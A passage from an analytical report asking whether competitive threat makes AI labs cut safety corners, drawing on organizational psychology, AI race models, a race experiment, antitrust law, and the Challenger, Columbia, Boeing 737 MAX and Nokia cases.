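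Gilbert's remedy doesn't fit an AI lab well. A newspaper could leave its online unit alone to build a new business, but a lab needs its safety staff to interrupt the main business. A safety team with its own building and budget may be free to think clearly but have no influence on the launch date. It seems easier for a lab to copy the other part of the remedy, bringing in outsiders before the plan is fixed.

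Experiments give some idea of why people keep to a routine under threat. In *Market disruption, innovation, and uncertainty*, Zürn, Buder and Unfried (2024) gave 150 Americans six business scenarios, each framed at random as a threat or an opportunity, and asked whether the company should innovate. Participants chose innovation 72% of the time when a scenario was framed as an opportunity and 65% when it was framed as a threat. In a second experiment, which asked about pride and regret just before the choice, the figures were 77% and 58%.

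The researchers suggest that people's lower willingness to innovate under threat need not contradict prospect theory. Under threat, doing nothing also looks uncertain, so innovation seems less risky by comparison and appeals less to someone seeking risk. That can only be part of the explanation, because participants still considered innovation the riskier option in 66% of the threats. Regret may matter more. Participants expected to regret a failed innovation more under threat, and those who expected more regret innovated less, though regret accounted for only a small part of the effect in the statistical analysis. The participants were members of the public making hypothetical decisions. The experiments also had no neutral scenarios, so opportunities may have made people more willing to innovate while threats had no effect.

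If regret does make people favor the status quo, its effect at a lab depends on what staff regard as the status quo. At a company that launches every few months, a launch goes ahead unless someone intervenes, so calling it off is a departure from the status quo, even though delay might look cautious from outside. The person who called it off could expect most of the blame if a rival took the market and the feared accident never happened.

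The reaction may also depend on the kind of threat. *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities* (Chattopadhyay, Glick and Huber, 2001), a test on companies, separated the features of a threat that matter in threat-rigidity theory from those that matter in prospect theory. Threats had the effects that earlier work on both theories predicted, but opportunities did not. Bromiley and Rau describe a later study by Chattopadhyay and other colleagues that distinguishes a threatened loss of resources from a threatened loss of control. A lab can face either. It expects to lose revenue when a rival's better model draws away customers, but it still decides how to respond, whereas the decision is no longer the lab's when a government bars its products, as the US Defense Department did to Anthropic. A reasonable guess is that lost revenue produces more gambling and lost control more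 rigidity, but nobody appears to have tested this on labs.

### Cautious staff, single-minded managers

Executives make a company's investment decisions, and employees below them may react differently to a threat. The downsizing study by Amabile and Conti followed an electronics company with more than 30,000 employees that announced job cuts of 12 to 15% in 1993. They surveyed 754 employees in four rounds, before, during and after the cuts. On a scale from 1 to 4, employees' ratings of the creativity of their work fell from 2.73 to 2.35. Five months after the cuts ended, they had recovered only to 2.54. Productivity ratings also fell but had nearly recovered by then, so managers who tracked only output would have missed the lasting drop in creativity.

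The company's own records are consistent with this. Staff numbers fell by 15%, while the number of inventions that employees reported to the company fell by 24%, so reported inventions per employee fell by about a tenth. One employee told the interviewers that people had stopped taking risks because they were worried about being laid off.

The cuts people expected predicted low creativity better than the cuts their department had already been through. This fits the idea of threat as an expected loss, and it suggests that a lab's staff might turn cautious on rumors of a failed funding round, before anyone loses a job. The evidence is modest because it comes from one company with no comparison firm, different people answered each round of questions, and all the downsizing measures together explained about 4% of the variation in creativity. An engineer who keeps quiet about a half-formed product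 idea might also keep quiet about a half-formed safety concern, but Amabile and Conti did not ask about such concerns.

Middle managers under pressure may become single-minded rather than timid. In *Coping with the Threat* (2026), Wang, Zhang and Qu studied how supervisors respond when directors tell them that results are poor. In a written-scenario experiment and a three-wave field study, this criticism made supervisors feel threatened, which led to a "bottom-line mentality", a concern with results that crowds out everything else. The effect was stronger in more competitive workplaces.

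The narrowing of attention described in the 1981 theory need not look like caution. A product manager at a lab who hears from the board that the last launch disappointed may think about little except the next one. The manager may stop paying attention to safety without ever deciding to take more risk with it, and an outsider might not be able to tell this from recklessness.

### A rich lab behind and a poor lab near failure

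Nobody has run the shipyard analysis on AI labs, and there are too few labs to do it well. The claims about labs below are inferences from shipbuilders, newspapers and consulting firms.

The first case is a lab with plenty of money whose latest model is clearly worse than a competitor's. Its leaders are far from the survival point, so they will probably focus on their aspiration level and treat the shortfall as a gap to close. The shifting-focus model predicts large bets, and Ref and colleagues' results suggest the bets will be largest when the lab is moderately behind. Gilbert's newspaper study suggests the lab will spend the money on more of what it already does. The most likely result is a much bigger training run that follows the usual recipe and goes through the usual tests. Combining a bold increase in scale with rigid methods is bad if the bigger model has abilities the usual tests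 can't detect.

All this assumes that the rich lab cares how it compares with its rivals, though the shipbuilders apparently did not when they made these decisions. If the lab's revenue is still growing quickly, its leaders may not feel they have failed.

A poor lab near failure will probably focus on the survival point. The shipyard results predict that it will cancel expensive projects and hold on to its cash. A shipbuilder in trouble saved money and reduced the danger to the company by not expanding its factory, but at a lab, saving money can conflict with safety. Another month of safety testing takes staff time and computing power, and it delays revenue the lab may need to pay its bills. Releasing the model now is the financially cautious decision, even though it may put everyone else at greater risk.

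The limit that Ref and colleagues describe would not help here, because a company with no money can't build a dock but can still skip a test. A poor lab may therefore be cautious about spending money and still take risks to save it. The owners studied by Wennberg and colleagues tried to grow when their firms were close to failing, which gives some further reason to think such a lab would rush a product out rather than wait to fail. Records of accidents and product recalls would test the idea more directly than investment figures do.

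Attention to the survival point could also make a poor lab more cautious. A major accident might put it out of business, while a rich lab could pay the damages and carry on. If the poor lab's leaders thought an accident was the most likely way for the company to fail, they would test more. The prediction therefore depends on whether they are focused on accidents or on running out of money. They will usually focus on money, because they can estimate when it will run out and the finance department reports on it every month. The risk of an accident is a matter of probabilities, and March and Shapira found that managers respond weakly to those. Leaders of a lab that has recently had a bad accident, or watched a competitor have one, might focus on accidents instead.

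It can be hard to tell which kind of lab one is. Headcount worked as a measure of resources in shipbuilding because large yards had substantial assets and could raise money easily. A lab with thousands of employees may have committed to buy more computing power than its revenue can cover, which raises its survival point. A smaller lab inside a profitable parent company may be much safer, as long as the parent wants to keep it. A better measure would be how many months a lab could meet its commitments without new investment. That number can change within a week if a funding round fails, and the same executives who had been betting heavily on catching up could start looking for ways to save time and cash.

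## Could incentives alone explain why labs cut corners?

Incentives alone could explain why a lab skips a month of testing. Its leaders may know the risk, hear every objection and release the model anyway because being first is worth more to them than the extra safety. This explanation doesn't require stress, narrowed attention or habit. It is the simplest alternative to threat rigidity, and economists have developed it in far more detail than anyone has developed threat rigidity for AI labs.

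### The original race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and otherwise causes a disaster.

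A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams trims its safety level s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the trim gains it εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those a disaster is now more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop trimming when the gain equals the cost, at

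s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. More teams and more enmity therefore mean less safety. A larger μ means more safety, because skill then counts for more in the race and skimping for less.

If every team knows how capable the others are, the most capable team wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up must cut its own safety below s − Δ to overtake it, so overtaking is worth slightly less than s − Δ to the runner-up. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the fraction of a safe outcome's value that the runner-up loses if the leader wins. The leader can therefore deter the runner-up by setting s to Δ/e, so if its lead halves, its safety does too.

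With μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know where they stand in the race, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Knowing that a rival is close behind gives a team another reason to cut corners.

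The danger in this model arises without any team making a mistake. It comes from the assumptions that there is a single winner, that precautions always slow a team down, and that each team chooses once and cannot respond to the others. The first assumption fits today's labs poorly, since several of them sell competing models and the second-best lab can still earn a lot of money. Setting a lower value for enmity in the model can partly allow for this.

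### Racing toward an expected loss

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) studied firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Above a critical number of firms, they all keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

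Dziuda explained this odd result in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work. A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win. On this account, a chief executive who warns of catastrophe, asks for regulation and spends billions on the next model need not be confused or insincere.

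The result holds only if speed and safety compete for the same resources, such as staff time or computing power. Reading a memo or inviting the head of safety to a meeting takes little of either, so the model doesn't explain why a lab would skimp on those.

Some lab leaders say they would slow down if everyone did. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) tries to explain why firms with these preferences might still not stop.

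In one model, two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Going further raises a firm's profit but also the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, neither goes past the point where the growth in profit from continuing no longer exceeds the rate at which disaster threatens. But if firms learn of a stop only after a long delay, racing forever can become an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone.

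Distrust has a similar effect. Fudenberg and Koh supposed that each firm thinks its rival might keep racing whatever happens. In the version where both firms would rather stop immediately, enough suspicion makes them race until disaster in every equilibrium, even if both are rational.

A rigid lab looks a lot like the type of competitor that never stops. If another lab believes that this rival launches out of habit and will not respond to anything, it may rationally choose to race. Threat rigidity could therefore explain one lab's behavior while incentives explain the other's, even in the same race.

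In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can slow down and speed up again. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm's capability gets ahead of it. Suppose that the firms' top speed is 1 and safety knowledge advances at half that speed. Suppose also that each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit at a proportional rate of 2, while each unit of its rival's capability lowers that profit at a proportional rate of 1. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, the growth rate of each firm's profit rises by 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. If the risk of disaster, averaged suitably over the race, is below 0.5 per unit of time, both firms do better by racing, and in the model they race.

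A firm that slows down alone gives up more (0.5 × 2 = 1) because its rival keeps gaining on it. If the risk is above 1, a leader does better to slow down even when its rival never does. If the risk is between 0.5 and 1, both firms racing and both firms slowing down are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. In one example with a risk of 0.9, a leader whose rival never slows down earns only 1.5% less by slowing down than by racing, but that is enough to make it race.

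In the equilibrium with restraint, the firm that is behind always races to catch up, while the leader may pause and wait for it. Secrecy makes restraint harder in the middle range of risk, since a firm that can hide its internal progress can build a lasting lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside a lab could shorten the time it takes a rival to notice.

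The later models' conclusion is compatible with the 2013 model's finding that information is dangerous, because the two concern different uses of information. In the 2013 model, a team learns how close its rival is and can respond only by cutting safety. In the later models, a firm can see its rival slow down and then slow down too. Labs now learn a good deal about one another's released AI models, which gives them reasons to hurry, but much less about unreleased ones, which they would need to watch to slow down together.

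### How much of the hurry is competition?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to measure two forces that drive labs to race. Labs compete for a commercial prize, and each bears only part of the risk its speed creates. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs take 18 months to get through this period, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%.

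Gan calculates that removing the contest first closes more than 90% of the gap between those two probabilities. That share depends on which force one removes first, and averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. The average falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

These numbers can't show that competition makes real labs hurry. Gan assumed that racing labs devote half their computing power to making models more capable, then set the strength of competition so that a profit-maximizing lab would choose that share. At this pace, a month's delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 8.3 percentage points. Impatience and the shared risk explain only 0.75 points of the reduction that labs forgo, and Gan's method attributes the rest to competition, even if labs hurry partly out of habit.

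### When a rival's warning looks like a trick

Threat rigidity predicts that a lab under pressure will ignore warnings. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, gives a reason why a clear-headed lab might do something similar. In the model, two labs each have a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to share its evidence with the other.

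A lab that receives a warning from a rival has to consider that the rival would benefit if the lab slowed down. If labs disclose only their most alarming evidence, others trust shared evidence less. A warning is most credible when the lab that receives it is close to verifying the danger on its own.

The model also contains a "hysteresis trap", in which labs stay on their old course well past the point where changing it would make sense. Each lab fears losing its place in the race, so it sets too high a threshold of risk for taking action, and even compelling warnings fail to produce joint action. An outsider who saw a lab carry on after a serious warning could not tell whether the cause was this trap or threat rigidity.

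### A race between 338 people

There is little direct evidence on whether people behave as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs.

In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit for the round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

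Unsafe moves also raised a player's risk of a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The risk applied only to players who won or tied. A player who always chose Unsafe faced the maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and one who chose it half the time faced half that risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main hypotheses, and the results supported neither. They expected players to be more cautious at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but players chose Unsafe 56.4% of the time at 90% and 55.8% at 60%. They also expected a player's taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe moves, but it did not. They later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, whose players chose Unsafe somewhat more often, 64% of the time.

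The findings that gave the paper its title come from exploratory analysis after these failures. The better-supported one is that players tended to choose Unsafe after an opponent had done so. The coefficient ranges from 0.607 to 0.863 across the main models, so the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after an opponent's Unsafe move. In the preregistered model, the coefficient is smaller (0.282) and just misses the usual 5% significance threshold (p = 0.057).

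The effect of falling behind is much less robust. In the fullest model, each step of lead lowers the log-odds of an Unsafe move by 0.296 (p = 0.048), which cuts the odds by about a quarter. If the model leaves out what the player did in the first round, the coefficient shrinks to −0.238 and is no longer significant (p = 0.113). In simpler models without interactions between variables, the coefficient is positive, meaning players who were ahead took slightly more risk. The registered model gives −0.286 (p = 0.064).

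Even the figure of −0.296 applies only when both players had just chosen Safe. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the model adds 0.466 to that figure, so the effect of a lead becomes positive. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that labs become reckless when they fall behind.

The prize alone gives players a good reason to take risks when they are behind, although the title suggests fear. In a nine-round race (the expected length) with a maximum risk of 90%, a player who always plays Safe against an opponent who does the same ties and earns 59 units. Against that opponent, one Unsafe move carries a 10% risk of losing everything but otherwise wins the race outright, which raises expected earnings to about 99 units. Nine Unsafe moves lower them to about 12. A calculating player would want to be only slightly ahead, and would take a risk after falling half a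 step behind.

The experiment therefore can't separate calculation from rigidity. Everyone had a rival, so it also can't show that rivalry increases risk-taking. The players had no staff to consult, and the screen automatically showed them their opponent's moves, progress and risk. People who started with Unsafe tended to choose it more often later, which is slight evidence of habit, but a player's previous move did not reliably make the same move more likely.

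### Telling a calculating lab from a rigid one

Three executives who approve a launch over a weekend may be saving time. Consulting twenty colleagues takes days, so incentives alone could lead a lab to skip it, just as they could lead it to skip a test. Ignoring available information that takes almost no time to read is better evidence of threat rigidity. A clear-headed decision-maker has no reason to refuse such information, since anyone who reads a report can still decide to go ahead. If executives launch without reading a two-page memo that the safety team has already finished, threat rigidity explains that more easily than the race models do.

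A lab can have reasons to avoid information even when it is free. A finding can trigger the lab's own rules, as when OpenAI had to pause some work on Astra, or create legal liability, so leaders might calculate that they would rather not know. The most informative cases would therefore involve evidence that triggers no rule and creates no liability.

Asking the leaders afterwards what the case against release was would also help. Leaders in the hysteresis trap know about the danger but have set their threshold for acting too high, so they should be able to describe the evidence accurately and explain why they went ahead. Rigid leaders are more likely to have missed the evidence or to remember a simplified version of it. A lab may be sensible to distrust a rival's warning, but the early-warning model includes no similar reason for it to distrust its own testers.

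The accounts also differ over labs that are ahead. In the 2013 model, a leader becomes more careful as its lead grows, and in the model with pausing, it may wait for its rival. Threat rigidity doesn't directly predict how a lab will behave from its rank, because executives at a leading lab can feel threatened too. If a lab with a long lead dropped its tests because of a rumor about a competitor, incentives alone would therefore be a hard way to explain it. But labs hide their best models, so a lab may not know how long its lead is, and hurrying could be a reasonable precaution.

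If a lab that is behind rushes, that alone is weak evidence of threat rigidity, because the race models also predict it, as does prospect theory in some conditions. Which tests the lab skips is better evidence. A lab weighing its incentives would drop the tests that add the least safety for the time they take, even if it has always run them. Under threat rigidity, a lab would keep its familiar tests and skip unfamiliar ones, including a new test for a danger that only its latest model poses.

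A third comparison is how labs behave when pressure lifts. If a rival postpones its launch by three months, a calculating lab has less to lose by waiting and should restore some of the checks it had dropped. A rigid lab may keep its habits after the threat has passed, much as creativity at the electronics company stayed lower after the job cuts ended.

Even a calculating lab can't rebuild a safety team in a week, so slow recovery alone doesn't show rigidity. The comparison works best for things a lab can restore immediately, such as a safety official's place in the launch meeting. A calculating lab might still launch on the original date to win customers while its rival is absent. But if nobody at the lab considered using the extra time, habit is the more likely explanation.

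### Changing the payoffs

If incentives are the cause, the remedy is to change what a lab gains by hurrying. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that fewer firms, credible commitments to go slower, or a cautious public project can improve the outcome in some circumstances. According to UChicago Harris, one company's convincing commitment should lead its competitors to slow down too. Gan is less hopeful about a lab acting alone, because in Gan's model rivals only partly match the slowdown and one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule.

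Gan also applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. In the model, audits can reduce risk by improving safety work, but they don't slow the race because each lab still gains as much from speeding up. Even if every lab had to use a quarter of its computing power for safety, the modeled chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 53.6%.

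Changing a lab's incentives would help less if its leaders are rigid, because they would have to notice the change and then think of a different response. A fine large enough to endanger the company could make things worse by adding to the threat. Changing how people at such a lab make decisions makes more sense, for example by having someone argue against each release. That would do little at a lab whose executives already understand their position, because they would listen to a good case for delay and launch anyway. It would also do little about clauses that let a lab weigh its risks against its competitors', since those may be a considered response to a race.

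Cooperation between labs can counter rigidity or change incentives, depending on its form. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several forms, including testing one another's models, reporting accidents and near misses, sharing computing power for safety work, and pausing together when a model crosses a danger threshold. Cross-testing brings in people with different habits, which helps counter rigidity. It also lets a rival check a danger for itself, so a warning is less likely to look like a trick. A joint pause changes the incentives, because no participant loses ground to another.

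American antitrust law makes the joint pause the harder of the two. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts condemn some agreements outright, such as price fixing, and weigh the benefits and harms of most others. A court could easily see a joint pause as an agreement to restrict output, a classic violation. OpenAI's charter might raise the same problem, because it commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI and start assisting it. Doing so would probably require an agreement with the other developer.

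Joint research has more protection under antitrust law. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act directs courts to weigh the benefits of qualifying projects and limits damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. But it excludes agreements that restrict output. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission also withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which had described arrangements unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

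Legal uncertainty can discourage cooperation that a court would allow. In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on what safety coordination the law permits. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only ones they had already released. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may be the reason, though both companies also had trade secrets to protect. Labs share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, but Felstead notes that few details of this sharing are public.

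Felstead proposes that Congress permit restrictions on output that address a specific danger, under a transparent process with a time limit and outside review. Labs could also ask the Justice Department to review a plan before they carry it out. Either step could reduce the legal risk of a joint pause, but the labs would still need a quick way to check whether their rivals had stopped.

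## What did pressure do to safety decisions at NASA, Boeing and elsewhere?

The inquiries into the Challenger and Boeing 737 MAX accidents are some of the best evidence on whether pressure changes how organizations make decisions, because investigators could question the people involved and demand their documents. Few organizations otherwise publish a record of who attended a meeting, what they had read beforehand and who objected. Researchers who studied Nokia found that fear kept bad news from its leaders while the company was losing to a rival. In the American nuclear industry, a threat had nearly the opposite effect.

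### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing all seven astronauts. The morning was very cold, and rubber seals called O-rings had failed to close a joint in one of the rocket boosters, letting hot gas escape.

The pressure on NASA went back to the shuttle's origins. Around 1970, human spaceflight was at risk of ending, and perhaps NASA with it. NASA's head, James Fletcher, won approval for the shuttle by promising more technical progress and larger savings than the agency could deliver, according to Business of Government. He also presented the shuttle as the nation's main launcher, so customers came to depend on its schedule. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported in June 1986, found that NASA was aiming for 24 flights a year by 1990, although nine flights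 in 1985 had already strained it. Many contract workers at the Kennedy Space Center had worked 72 hours a week or more. In its recommendation on flight rates, reprinted in NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*, the commission described a "relentless pressure" to fly more often.

This was a chronic strain, and nobody was about to cancel the program that January. The immediate threats were smaller ones, another delay for NASA managers and an unhappy major customer for Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters.

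On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at liftoff would be about 26°F. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and more soot had blown past the seals on that flight than on any other. In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended that NASA not launch below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was appalled by the recommendation but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, challenged Thiokol's reasoning. Thiokol asked for a five-minute break to talk privately, which lasted about thirty minutes.

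About ten engineers and four managers took part in the private discussion. Two of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they felt nobody was listening. The most senior manager, Jerald Mason, then said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers decided without polling the engineers and told NASA that Thiokol now recommended launching.

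At NASA, the dispute never reached the people with final authority over the launch. Mulloy's boss, Stanley Reinartz, chose not to take it to the next level of management, against his deputy's advice. Late that night, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle program, and discussed ice on the pad and the booster recovery ships, but did not mention the O-rings. The commission found that neither Aldrich nor the launch director nor the head of spaceflight at headquarters had known that Mulloy had also waived a formal launch constraint on the joint six times in a row. The launch director testified that he and his colleagues would not have launched if they had known about the 53°F limit.

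This considerably supports the information prediction, because the top officials heard no dissent. Nobody told NASA's safety staff about the teleconference either. But the managers who changed Thiokol's recommendation had listened to the objections for hours, and Lund and Mason remembered their final discussion as calm and rational. The standard of proof had changed. Boisjoly testified that the engineers had to prove the launch was unsafe, whereas contractors normally had to prove it was safe. Lund said he did not notice the reversal until days later, which is probably the best evidence of narrowed attention in the case.

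The managers also had ambiguous evidence. Soot had blown past the seals on a launch at 75°F too, and when NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't. A manager under no pressure might have made the same mistake.

The control prediction fits Thiokol but not NASA. At Thiokol, a decision that had involved about fourteen people passed to four senior managers. At NASA, middle managers kept the decision from their superiors, and the commission found that managers at Marshall tended to contain problems in this way. If an AI lab worked like NASA, its chief executive could personally approve every launch while managers lower down decided which dangers mattered.

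### Getting used to damaged seals

The sociologist Diane Vaughan explains the accident in a way that does not depend on anyone feeling threatened that evening. She studied the Challenger decision for years and later worked for the board that investigated the loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. She compares the two accidents in a chapter of *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (NASA, 2006). She uses the term "normalization of deviance" for how NASA came to accept the warning signs.

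Engineers first found O-ring erosion after the second shuttle flight. The design did not allow for any, but they examined the damage, calculated that the seal could tolerate more, and accepted the erosion. That decision became the precedent for later ones. Later warnings were easy to discount. A flight with erosion might be followed by one with little or none, which made a fix seem to have worked. Some incidents happened in such unusual conditions that engineers did not expect them to happen again. Eventually erosion became so common that they took it as a sign that the booster was working as predicted. The booster project stopped classifying it as an anomaly, so the system that tracked anomalies from flight to flight no longer recorded it.

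The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident described a similar progression, in which NASA and Thiokol failed to recognize the problem, then failed to fix it and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. Vaughan attributes the disaster more to the organization than to its managers' mistakes. Years of tight budgets had turned NASA's technical culture into what she calls a culture of production, which valued schedules, efficiency and obedience to the hierarchy. The division of work also concealed the problem. Senior officials and safety reviewers relied on the booster engineers for information, and those engineers had concluded that erosion was acceptable. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, which can occur without anyone hiding information.

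People can normalize deviance while following every procedure. Vaughan found that NASA's staff were more confident in their decisions because they had followed the rules. They also stopped flights to fix problems they recognized as dangerous, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine. This is hard to reconcile with any account in which managers knew the seals might fail and gambled to protect the schedule.

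It is also a problem for threat rigidity. The slide began on the second flight, years before the teleconference, and many participants in the teleconference did not think they were in a crisis. The group followed its usual prelaunch procedure, which gave engineers a secondary role, although the situation was new and nothing prevented a different approach. NASA would probably have followed the same procedure without the threat, so this is weak support for the prediction that threat makes groups rely more on routine. There is no sign that the threat made the habit stronger.

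Still, both explanations may be partly right. Normalization explains why the managers believed the seals were safe enough, and pressure may explain why they demanded so much proof from the people who disagreed. A researcher could try to separate the two by checking whether standards fell when pressure rose or after each safe flight. But at NASA the flight rate and the number of safe returns rose together, so the shuttle's history can't settle the question.

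The Columbia accident fits normalization better. Foam from the fuel tank damaged the shuttle's heat-protection tiles on its first flight, and NASA treated this as a maintenance matter from the start. When a large piece hit Columbia during its launch in January 2003, managers had 16 days before reentry to find out how bad the damage was. NASA had decentralized the team in charge so that it could gather information quickly, but the team operated in a centralized way and gave engineers little say. Managers blocked the engineers' attempts to get satellite pictures because the engineers had not gone through the proper channels. Taking the pictures would also have prolonged the mission and probably delayed an important later launch.

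That fits the control prediction more clearly than anything at NASA in 1986. But the managers believed the foam was harmless. If anything worried them, it was the schedule. NASA's ordinary deference to rank could also have produced the same result.

### Boeing and the fear of a new aircraft

Boeing's case is closer to an AI lab's because it involves a rival. Airbus had announced the A320neo, a competitor to Boeing's best-selling aircraft, the 737. Boeing could have designed a new plane, but it chose to modify the 737 again. The 737 MAX was the twelfth variation on an aircraft that regulators first certified in 1967. Two of them crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

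The MAX had larger engines, which changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly until the pilots lost control. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, traces many of the decisions behind the crashes to cost and schedule pressure. Senior program officials kept a countdown clock in their conference room. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the testing of the plane's electronics to save money. The following year, managers rejected an engineer's request for an extra airspeed indicator, partly because it might have forced airlines to train pilots in simulators.

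Boeing's response to a new competitor fits the routine prediction well. Under threat, it updated a familiar aircraft and certified it as a version of the old one. It treated MCAS similarly. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from earlier disasters, describes how Boeing argued to regulators that the system's record on a military tanker was sufficient evidence of its safety. The version on the MAX had important differences. Like the newspapers in Gilbert's study, Boeing spent heavily on its response but kept to familiar practices.

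Boeing also had good commercial reasons for doing so. Modifying the 737 was quicker and cheaper than designing a new plane, and it spared customers the cost of simulator training. An executive who calmly considered every option might have made the same choice.

Incentives also explain much of how Boeing handled information about MCAS. In a Boeing simulator in 2012, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when the system activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about this result. In June 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might lead to more certification work and training. In March 2016, two senior managers approved a redesign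 that made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not establish that Boeing had coordinated the redesign's approval with the request to the FAA.

People who plan how to describe a system so that a regulator will ask fewer questions understand the relevant facts well enough to see which ones are inconvenient. Threat rigidity's prediction about information concerns what decision-makers take in, and there is less evidence about that. The committee concluded that the chief project engineer, Michael Teal, had approved MCAS without fully understanding it. In 2015 a Boeing employee had asked whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing delivered the plane with that weakness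 anyway. In June 2018 a plant supervisor, Ed Pierson, wrote to the general manager that the pace of production was endangering safety. He got a meeting five weeks later, and production continued to speed up.

The Boeing case offers almost no support for the control prediction. Senior managers approved the redesign, but nothing suggests they had taken that decision over from anyone else. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, 39% of respondents said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Authority had moved down, from the FAA to employees of the company under pressure, and those employees were not all free to use it.

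### Fear at Nokia

Nokia's loss of the smartphone market is among the best-documented cases of a threat changing what people in a company told one another, though it was not a safety failure. Timo Vuori and Quy Huy's 2016 study of it drew on 76 interviews with top and middle managers, engineers and outside experts. Nokia was the world's largest phone maker when Apple introduced the iPhone in 2007. Six years later, Nokia agreed to sell its phone business to Microsoft.

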